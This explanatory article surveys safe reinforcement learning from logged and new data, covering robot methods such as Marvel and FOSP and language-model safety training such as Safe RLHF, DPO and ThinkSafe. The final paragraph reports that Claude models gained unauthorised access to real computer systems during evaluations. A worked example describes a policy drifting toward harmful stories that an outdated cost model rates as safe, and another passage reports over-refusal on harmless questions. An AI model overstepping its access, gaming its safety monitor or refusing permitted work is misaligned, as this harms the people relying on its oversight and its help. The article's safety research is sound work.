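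The averages are over the actions that π₀ would take. These targets contain neither CPQ's penalty on unlogged actions nor its filter on rewards. The logarithm adds a small bonus where the policy spreads its probability over several actions. With α = 0.001, a next action with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.001 × 2.3 = 0.0023. The bonus raises both predicted reward and predicted cost, but α_C is half of α because Chen and colleagues want the reward critic to encourage exploration and the cost critic to be accurate.

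To test the step, they ran the offline policy in the simulator from many starting state-action pairs and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the true totals with the order of the critics' predictions. The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Critic | Starting pairs | BallCircle, before → after | CarRun, before → after |
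|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | from the log | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.51 → 0.83 |
| Reward | random | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost | from the log | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Cost | random | −0.25 → 0.36 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

Before realignment, the critics mostly ranked actions worse than chance. The log evidently contained better information about reward and cost than the critics had learned from it offline. Realignment helped much less on random pairs, many of which are missing from the log, and in CarRun the cost critic still barely distinguished dangerous pairs from safe ones.

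Chen and colleagues also prove that after K rounds the error of either critic is at most

√(Cε) / (1 − γ) + γ^K × (error before realignment)

where C is the concentrability coefficient of π₀ and ε covers the limits of the data and the network. With γ = 0.99, 500 rounds reduce the second term to less than 1% of the original error. The bound averages the error over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Fine-tuning soon leads the agent to others, for which the theorem promises nothing.

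Chen and colleagues found that the realigned estimates tended to be too optimistic there. They regard this as useful because it encourages the agent to explore beyond the log. The optimism is much less desirable if the unexplored action is dangerous, because realignment has just removed the penalty that kept the agent away from it.

Their ablations on BallCircle show which critic mattered more:

| Realigned critics | Final reward / cost |
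|---|---|
| Both, with the bonus | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| Both, without the bonus | 511.3 / 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 / 11.2 |
| Cost critic only | 64.1 / 5.3 |
| Both, but starting from random critics | 1.2 / 51.0 |

Correcting the cost critic alone left the agent about as conservative as it was early in direct fine-tuning. This is consistent with the distorted reward critic being the main obstacle. The bonus has a surprisingly large effect given how small it is compared with the reward of about 3 per step that a good policy earns here.

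### Controlling the multiplier

Realignment makes the agent less conservative, so the multiplier has to adjust quickly. In BallCircle, realigned critics led to serious violations when the multiplier started at 0 and followed the ordinary update. Starting it at 0.65 kept the cost under control, but a suitable starting value isn't known in advance.

Marvel therefore uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its trend. Earlier work had already used PID control for multipliers in online training. If e is the latest episode cost minus the limit,

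I ← max(0, I + K_I × e)

λ = max(0, K_P × (smoothed e) + I + K_D × (recent rise in smoothed cost))

The middle term, I, is the ordinary multiplier. Suppose the limit is 20, the latest cost is 60, the smoothed excess is 30 and the smoothed cost has recently risen by 15. With K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.002, K_D = 0.01 and a previous I of 0.10, the three terms are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15, so λ is 0.63, whereas the ordinary update alone would give 0.18. Once the cost settles at the limit, the first and last terms are zero and λ equals I.

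The controller also adapts its own strength. If c̄ is the average of recent smoothed costs, σ their standard deviation and d the limit, each update sets

K_P ← K_P × (1 + 0.05 × (c̄ − d) / c̄), and K_I in the same way

K_D ← K_D × (1 + 0.05 × σ / c̄)

and keeps each K between a tenth and ten times its initial value. An average cost of 40 strengthens the first two by 2.5% per update, and an average of 10 weakens them by 5%. With fixed strengths, the average cost was close to the limit but individual readings often went far above it.

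The rule can weaken the controller much faster than it strengthens it. If the average cost falls to 1, the factor is 1 + 0.05 × (1 − 20) = 0.05, so a single update can reduce K_P and K_I to their minimum. Returning to their initial values would then take about 93 updates at an average cost of 40. A long period of low cost could therefore leave the controller at its weakest when the agent first tries something dangerous.

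However it is tuned, Marvel's controller uses only the cost measured in new episodes, so careful behaviour in the log cannot hide the current policy's violations.

### Marvel's results

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks with five random seeds each and a cost limit of 20. The logs combined DSRL data with data from random actions. The table gives reward and cost for six tasks after a fifth of the online training, or 100 updates on the first four tasks and 800 on the last two.

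| Task | Marvel | Direct fine-tuning | From scratch | Offline policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 580.3 / 19.2 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 170.8 / 88.9 | 166.0 / 11.0 |
| BallRun | 276.0 / 5.8 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 1,055.9 / 75.4 | 262.0 / 3.0 |
| CarCircle | 330.6 / 18.8 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 49.1 / 16.4 | 265.0 / 14.0 |
| CarRun | 537.9 / 17.0 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 337.1 / 74.3 | 544.0 / 72.0 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 39.0 |
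| HalfCheetah | 1,343.6 / 19.2 | 1,695.9 / 180.5 | 39.3 / 0.0 | 113.0 / 17.0 |

Marvel stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks and earned 3.5 times the offline policy's reward in BallCircle. Its average costs were so close to the limit of 20 that many individual episodes probably exceeded it. On AntRun, one of the other four tasks, fine-tuning did not improve reward or cost much.

Some of the starting policies were unsafe. The offline policy for CarRun had a cost of 72, more than three times the limit, and the one for AntCircle had a cost of 39. In both cases, Marvel brought the cost within the limit with almost no loss of reward.

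The quality of the starting policy made little difference to the end result. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a better offline policy in BallCircle, which started with a reward of 446.0 and a cost of 6.0. After fine-tuning, its reward was 605.4 and its cost was 20.9, compared with 603.9 and 19.8 for the weaker policy.

### Better reward or knowledge of danger?

These results show that Marvel reaches a high reward within the limit after few online updates. They are much weaker evidence that the agent learned from the log what to avoid.

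Marvel's cost often rises sharply at the start of fine-tuning, before the controller brings it down. In one test, Chen and colleagues started CarRun from a safe BEAR-Lagrangian policy with a cost of 17.0. After 100 updates, Marvel's cost was 60.0, which was over the limit, and it fell to 19.2 only by the end of training.

Training from scratch produced a final policy within the safety limit on five of the six tasks, usually with less reward than Marvel. A safe final policy on those tasks therefore did not require the log, although the log may have helped training reach one sooner.

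Chen and colleagues also plot the highest reward so far against the total cost since training began, and Marvel reached a given reward at the least total cost. But like a count of violations, this measure depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how safely it acts. Suppose the limit is a cost of 20 per episode. An agent that learns its task in 100 episodes at a cost of 40 each exceeds the limit every time and accumulates 4,000. An agent that takes 1,000 episodes at a cost of 10 each never exceeds the limit, but it accumulates 10,000 and so looks worse.

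The best evidence that the log carries safety information is that the cost critic's ranking improved. In CarRun, realigning only the reward critic made the cost rise steeply past the limit, so the realigned cost critic helped restrain the agent. But this compares a corrected critic with a badly distorted one. A clearer test would give two agents the same reward critic and controller, let only one use logged costs, and compare their violations after the same number of episodes.

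Some of the gain in reward may also reflect the choice of CPQ. Chen and colleagues trained a constrained decision transformer, a network that generates actions for a requested reward and cost, on the log alone. In BallCircle, it reached a reward of 521.7, or 86% of Marvel's final reward, at a cost of 18.3. But it broke the cost limit on four of the six tasks, so it was not a general substitute.

SAC-Lagrangian went far over the cost limit on four tasks, even with the log in its replay buffer and Marvel's controller. Marvel drops the log after realignment and starts its online buffer empty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the log, because SAC-Lagrangian also lacked realigned critics. Chen and colleagues also did not test RLPD's fixed half-and-half batches in this setting.

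### The offline policy as a guide

An alternative is to leave the offline policy unchanged and use it to guide a new one. According to Chen and colleagues, Guided Online Distillation (2024) trains a large transformer based on the language model GPT-2 on the log, then uses it as the guide. The method follows Jump-start RL, in which the guide acts first and the learning policy then takes over. With 200-step episodes, for example, the guide might control the first 150 steps in early episodes, the first 100 in later ones, and then the first 50.

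The learner gets practice in promising situations that it could not yet reach by itself. This can also be dangerous, because the guide may take it to situations that only a skilled driver can handle. For example, a car travelling at motorway speed becomes much less safe when the learner takes over from the guide.

Chen and colleagues did not test Guided Online Distillation, because they considered a comparison with such a large model unfair. They tested Jump-start RL with an ordinary network and their own multiplier controller. In BallCircle, its cost was 137.5 after 100 updates and 165.4 after 500, even though the guide's cost was only 11. This shows that a safe guide does not by itself make the learner safe, but Jump-start RL was not designed for cost limits, and the result may not hold for a stronger guide.

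Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, keep the guide available throughout fine-tuning. In simulation their agent sees only camera images, and on a real robot arm it also receives the position and orientation of the arm's tip. It learns a world model that turns these observations into a compact state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. During offline training, the policy imitates each logged action with a weight of

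u × exp(β₁A_R) + (1 − u) × exp(−β₂A_C)

where u is the estimated probability of avoiding all violations from the current state, and A_R and A_C measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average. Suppose an action is above average by 1 in both, and β₁ and β₂ are 1. Its weight is about 2.5 where u is 0.9 and 0.6 where u is 0.1. The policy thus seeks reward where it is probably safe and tries to reduce cost where it is not.

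Before fine-tuning, FOSP freezes this policy and creates a second one. At each step both propose an action, and the agent chooses between them with probabilities proportional to exp(score/α), where

score = Q_R / (largest possible reward) − Q_C / (largest possible cost)

If α = 0.1 and the frozen policy's action scores 0.3 while the new policy's scores 0.1, the agent takes the frozen policy's action 88% of the time. As the new policy improves, the agent takes its actions more often.

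The choice is less protective than a recovery policy because it has no risk threshold. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99, so the largest possible discounted cost is about 100. If the new action is certain to lead to one collision, its score drops by only about 0.01. If the predicted rewards are equal, the agent would still take that action 47% of the time.

### FOSP in simulation and on a robot arm

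Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five simulated navigation tasks. Each log had 600 trajectories, with 200 each from a safe policy, an unsafe policy and random actions. After half a million online steps, FOSP's average cost was 0.54. SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model method, averaged 1.77 when trained only online for the same number of steps, and it earned less reward on all five tasks.

A fairer test of pretraining compares SafeDreamer with and without it. The pretrained version had an average cost of 1.01 and an average reward of 12.5, against 1.77 and about 13 for the version without pretraining. The log seems to have improved safety but not reward. However, the two versions also planned their actions differently, so the log may not account for the whole difference.

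Logs with mostly safe data led to aggressive policies that earned high rewards but often broke the constraints, while logs with mostly unsafe data led to policies too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to the world model, which predicts costs badly when either safe or unsafe examples dominate. These results are more direct evidence than Marvel provides that recorded violations can teach an agent what to avoid.

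They also trained a Franka arm to reach a target without touching obstacles. People recorded 200 trajectories by remote control, and the arm touched an obstacle in 50 of them. The arm then faced three new situations: differently shaped obstacles, a differently shaped target, and more obstacles. The table gives totals over 20 tests in each situation.

| Stage | Reached the target, out of 60 | Hit an obstacle, out of 60 |
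|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18 | 32 |
| During fine-tuning | 24 | 25 |
| After fine-tuning | 35 | 14 |

Fine-tuning more than halved the collisions and nearly doubled the successes after only 40 updates. The policy trained on 50 recorded collisions had hit something in more than half of its first tests, a poor result for offline safety training under modest changes. At the end, the arm still collided in almost a quarter of tests. The tests compared the arm only with its own earlier stages, so they cannot show how many collisions training on the log prevented.

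### Fine-tuning to a stricter limit

Sometimes an operator wants a lower cost limit than the one an offline policy already meets. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer on logged trajectories labelled with their total cost, so that a user can request a cost limit at the start of an episode. As in QPT, a critic discards proposed actions that would exceed the remaining cost allowance.

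This works less well for limits below anything in the log. SaFormer's online stage therefore asks for even less than the operator wants:

1. Multiply the requested limit by a factor slightly below 1.
2. Run an episode with that request.
3. Label the new trajectory with the cost that it really had.
4. Add it to the log, retrain the network and repeat.

If the target is 3,700 and the factor is 0.99, the first request is 3,663 and the second is 3,626. The agent may miss both and incur a cost of 3,900. The trajectory is still useful because it is a correctly labelled example with a lower cost than any in the log.

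Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, after deleting every logged trajectory with a cost below 3,928. With a requested limit of 3,700, the offline policy's average cost was 4,046. After fine-tuning on 200 new trajectories, the average was 3,656. The fine-tuned policy also met the other four limits they tried, between 3,750 and 3,900, all of which the offline policy had exceeded.

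The network learned from the log how behaviour changes with the requested cost, and new episodes extended that relation to lower costs. Cost was the total torque on the robot's joints, a proxy for motor wear that accumulates smoothly. Missing the target by 9% for a few episodes does little harm, and each of those episodes brings the agent closer to it. The method would be much harder to justify if the cost were collisions, because an operator might not accept episodes in which the agent still exceeds the new limit.

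### When to preserve the policy and when the log

Marvel keeps the pretrained policy and discards the log, RLPD keeps the log and starts with an untrained policy, and FOSP keeps both. Li, Ni and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among these options in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their study measures only reward, on tasks without costs or constraints, so it does not test safety.

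The rule compares the average reward of the pretrained policy with the average reward of the trajectories in the log:

- If the policy is clearly better, fine-tuning should preserve the policy, for example by collecting new episodes with it before the first update.
- If the log is clearly better, fine-tuning should keep training on the log.
- If they are about equal, either choice should work equally well.

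The reasoning is that fine-tuning should protect the better source of knowledge while leaving the agent able to change. Li and colleagues express this as

best reward = starting level + stability + plasticity

The starting level is the higher of the two averages. Stability is the largest drop in reward below that level, written as a negative number, and plasticity is the gap between the worst and best rewards during fine-tuning. If the starting level is 80 and the reward drops to 50 before reaching 95, stability is −30 and plasticity is 45. The equation holds by definition, so only experiments can show whether the rule is useful.

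The experiments covered 63 combinations of task, log and pretraining method, with ten seeds each. The rule predicted the better kind of fine-tuning in 45 combinations and the wrong one in three. It was right in 43 of the 55 where the policy and the log clearly differed in performance, and in two of the eight where they were about equal.

For a safe agent, the source with more reward does not necessarily have more information about danger. The offline policy for CarRun earned a reward of 544, more than Marvel's 537.9 at the same stage, but its cost was 72. A rule based on reward might preserve the behaviour that fine-tuning had to correct.

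The rule has the opposite problem with a log of accidents. Trajectories in such a log usually have low reward, so almost any competent policy has a higher average, and the rule would favour the policy over the log. That may be sensible for learning the task, but it could discard the only examples of harm the agent has. An engineer could follow the rule for the task policy and still keep the accident log in the safety critic's buffer, as Recovery RL does.

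## Stored and newly sampled data in language-model safety training

Developers of language models face the same choice between logged and on-policy data. The state is the prompt, the action is the model's answer, and the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. The log is a stored set of answers, usually in pairs, with people's judgements of which is better or safer. On-policy data are answers that the current model writes during training.

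No sensor can measure the harm in a text the way a robot's sensors can record a collision, so a second model trained on stored judgements usually predicts how harmful each new answer is. New answers alone therefore don't show whether the policy is safe.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference training usually assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

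In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model r to the stored pairs to score how good an answer to a prompt x is. They then train the language model on new answers that the reward model scores. A penalty, β times the KL divergence, keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually its starting version.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither a reward model nor new answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For a given reward, the best policy π is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the stored pairs by minimising

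−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

where y₁ is the preferred answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The bracket is then 0.1 × log 100 ≈ 0.46, which corresponds to a preference probability of 61%, up from 50% at the start.

The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's probability had not changed and the rejected one's had fallen by a factor of 100. The lost probability would then go to answers outside the pair, which may never have been judged. Any log has this coverage problem, and *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well the method generalises beyond its training data.

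### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turns RLHF into a constrained optimization problem. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, the more detailed answer is more helpful but the refusal is more harmless, so a single ranking would conflate the two criteria. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

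The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and labels train a separate cost model C, which minimises

−log σ(C(more harmful answer) − C(less harmful answer)) − (sum over both answers of log σ(s × C(answer)))

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the answers, and the second pushes harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below it. A cost of 2 corresponds to a predicted probability of harm of 88%, and a cost of −3 to one of 5%.

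The language model then writes new answers, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier maximises their reward while keeping their average cost within a limit. The multiplier follows the rule

log λ ← log λ + αλ × (average cost − limit)

which keeps it positive. The average comes from the cost model's recent scores for new answers, so safe answers in the log cannot hide harmful ones from the current policy.

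Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the harm in every answer, but they limited the average instead because the stricter limit is hard to guarantee. A model can meet a limit on the average and still give some harmful answers.

Training started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and went through three rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote answers, crowdworkers labelled them, and new reward and cost models guided further training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

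The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. However, the new labels, new prompts, stricter limit and extra training were introduced together, so the result does not show how much the repeated labelling contributed.

Later work has mostly changed the constraint:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a constraint that must hold with high confidence.
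- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original multiplier rule to models that also process images.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates an answer. It also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces the reinforcement learning in Safe RLHF with supervised learning.

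A stricter constraint on predicted cost gives little protection if the cost model rates harmful answers as harmless.

### When the cost model is out of date

Suppose the stored answers include many blunt instructions for causing harm but very few harmful instructions inside short stories. The cost model gives blunt harmful answers a cost of +4, harmful stories −2 and harmless answers −4. Training then shifts the policy towards harmful stories, because they satisfy more users and appear safe. If 30% of new answers are harmful stories and the rest are harmless, the average predicted cost is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−4) = −3.4. With a cost limit of −3 and a step size of α = 0.1, one update lowers the multiplier λ from 1 to 0.96, even though 30% of the answers are harmful.

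New labels can correct this. Once crowdworkers have marked the stories as harmful and a retrained cost model gives them +4, the average rises to −1.6 and the multiplier rises to 1.15. Crowdworkers will find more of these stories by labelling answers from the current policy than by labelling stored ones. If one stored answer in 1,000 is a harmful story, labelling 10,000 more stored answers yields about ten examples, while labelling 1,000 answers from the current policy yields about 300.

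The cost models in Safe RLHF classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9in the third. Accuracy fell even though the later models were trained with new labels, which suggests that the later answers were harder to classify, perhaps partly because of the attack prompts. A cost model left unchanged after the first round would probably have done worse on those answers than the later models did, but Dai and colleagues did not report that test.

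An outdated cost model is also unreliable for evaluating the finished policy. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents an earlier safety dataset, reports that Safe RLHF lowered costs measured by a fixed cost model. The costs could have fallen because the answers became safer or because the cost model scored them as safer than they were. The crowdworkers' labels in *Safe RLHF* are much better evidence of safety.

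### Answers from the model itself or from others

New labels are expensive, so developers often use safe answers from a stronger model instead. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice with six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and varied only the source of the answers. When both answers in a pair came from the model itself, or both came from a pool of models, a separate reward model ranked them.

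They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. They also used a keyword test for stock refusal phrases. The table gives the average share of successful attacks across the six models.

| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | Judged by GPT-4o | Keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|
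| The model itself | The model itself | 14% | 54% |
| Pool of 11 models | The same pool | 22% | 36% |
| Stored dataset | Stored dataset | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | The model itself | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model | The model itself | 55% | 85% |
| Stored dataset | The model itself | 57% | 86% |

Training on each model's own answers gave the safest result for all six models when GPT-4o judged the responses. On the keyword test, training on answers from the pool of 11 models gave the safest result for five of them, and there was a tie for the sixth. GPT-4o's judgement is probably more reliable, because an answer can be harmless without containing a stock refusal, but the disagreement makes the smaller differences less certain.

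Using more of the model's own data did not always make it safer. Replacing the rejected answers in the stored dataset with the model's own raised the attack success rate from 26% to 57%. Wang and colleagues explain that when preferred and rejected answers come from different sources, the model can learn to tell the sources apart without learning what makes an answer safe. When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the model remained easy to attack.

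A simple classifier could also separate the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. Matching their length or relevance to the prompt, or cleaning up their format, did not solve the problem, so the exact shortcut is unknown.

The source of the answers made little difference on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the model's own answers and GPT-4o's led to the same average score. Measuring only general ability would therefore have missed the harm to safety. However, the effect is not always limited to safety. *CroCo* (2026), which studied other languages and did not test safety, found that DPO gained less from another model's answers than from the model's own.

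*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) still mixes sources, pairing refusals written by GPT-4o-mini with the most unsafe stored answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. Here too, the source of an answer reveals whether it is the preferred one.

### Teaching a model with its own refusals

A model's own answers are useful only if some of them show the desired behaviour. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. To obtain refusals, they began each harmful prompt with an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They used a safety classifier to remove unsafe answers, then trained the model on the rest without the instruction.

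The instruction was essential. Without it, Lee and colleagues kept a prompt only if five sampled answers were all safe. This test keeps 77% of prompts that the model answers safely 95% of the time, but only 3% of those it answers safely half the time. The filter therefore removes most of the prompts the model could learn from. An agent that never has an accident faces a similar problem.

Lee and colleagues measured safety as the average of the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so a lower score is better. Training Qwen3-8B on its own refusals lowered its score from 19.6 to 4.5. Training it on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger model, lowered the score only to 15.4, and training it on SafeChain, another set from a larger model, raised it to 29.4. Training on the model's own refusals gave the best score for six of seven models.

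The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 reached 13.6 and the model's own refusals 19.1, although STAR-1 reduced reasoning accuracy more. These datasets also differ in size and in how their creators selected the examples. A closer comparison gave two small models the same instruction and swapped their data. The safety score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B improved by 14.3 points with answers from Qwen3-1.7B and by about 8 with its own.

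Swapping the data always reduced reasoning ability, by as much as 22.6 points. In these experiments, training a model on its own answers preserved its abilities more consistently than it improved its safety.

### Does it matter when the model wrote the answers?

Both *More is Less* and *ThinkSafe* use answers that the model wrote before training. These answers are logged data, even though the model wrote them itself. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such answers match the model less and less as training changes it, and they compared this approach with two methods that keep sampling new answers. The first, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, here by their scores from a safety classifier. In the second, on-policy self-distillation, the current model writes an answer while a frozen copy, which also sees the instruction to refuse, indicates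 how likely each next token (word fragment) should be.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The added penalty in the second row keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

| Method | Answers | Safety score (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | stored | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with added penalty | stored | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
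| GRPO | new | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | new | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

Training on stored answers with the penalty gave the best safety score and took about a tenth of the time that self-distillation took. Using new answers is therefore not enough to make training safer. GRPO gives the model one score for a whole answer, while the other methods give guidance at every token. This difference may matter more than whether the answers are stored or new.

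In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion using OPSA, a refined version of self-distillation. On 500 harmful prompts, they found that a model and a copy of it given safety instructions differed mostly in the first ten tokens, where the model begins to comply or refuse. Imitating a stored answer gives every token equal weight, so the first ten tokens of a 500-token answer make up 2% of the training signal. OPSA instead corrects the current model most strongly where it differs from that copy.

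Fu and colleagues found that OPSA balanced safety and reasoning better than their own reproduction of ThinkSafe, with the largest gains on small models: 8.85 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. But neither study changed only the age of the answers. OPSA and ThinkSafe also use different training losses, and Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's safety instruction from 30 candidates by measuring how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They report that simple instructions often fail, which may explain why self-distillation did less well in the earlier comparison.

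Training on newly sampled answers does not prevent excessive caution either. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), GRPO training with a written safety policy cut Llama-3.2-3B's average harmful-answer rate from 19.3% to 5.6%. However, the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 92.0 to 79.4.

### Where the analogy with robots fails

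A language model that writes bomb-making instructions on an isolated computer harms nobody, apart from any distress it causes the people who have to read them. Developers can provoke and label thousands of such answers, whereas collecting comparable data from a robot would mean letting it cause thousands of collisions. In text-only training, stored answers therefore save labelling and computing time but rarely prevent harm during the training itself. Sampling more answers from the model does not provide a reliable judgement of which ones are harmful.

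Some robot methods also sample actions without carrying them out. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to simulated robots by pairing each logged action with one that the current policy proposes in the same state. The robot never takes the proposed action, so its cost is unobserved. PREFINE treats it as worse than an action from a safe trajectory and better than one from an unsafe trajectory.

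This assumption is often wrong. Late in training on the HalfCheetah running task, about 62% of comparisons had contradictory safety labels. Taking the comparison actions from the log where possible raised this to about 75%. A person can judge an unsent answer by reading it, but the danger of an untried movement depends on what would happen next.

A language model that uses tools is more like a robot, because it can run programs or reach other computers before anyone judges its output. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a several-week pause in higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. By 31 August most training had resumed, with a new classifier monitoring those environments, but some high-risk environments remained paused. Records of past incidents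 could help train a monitor for such agents without causing new incidents, much as records of collisions can be used to train a robot's safety critic.
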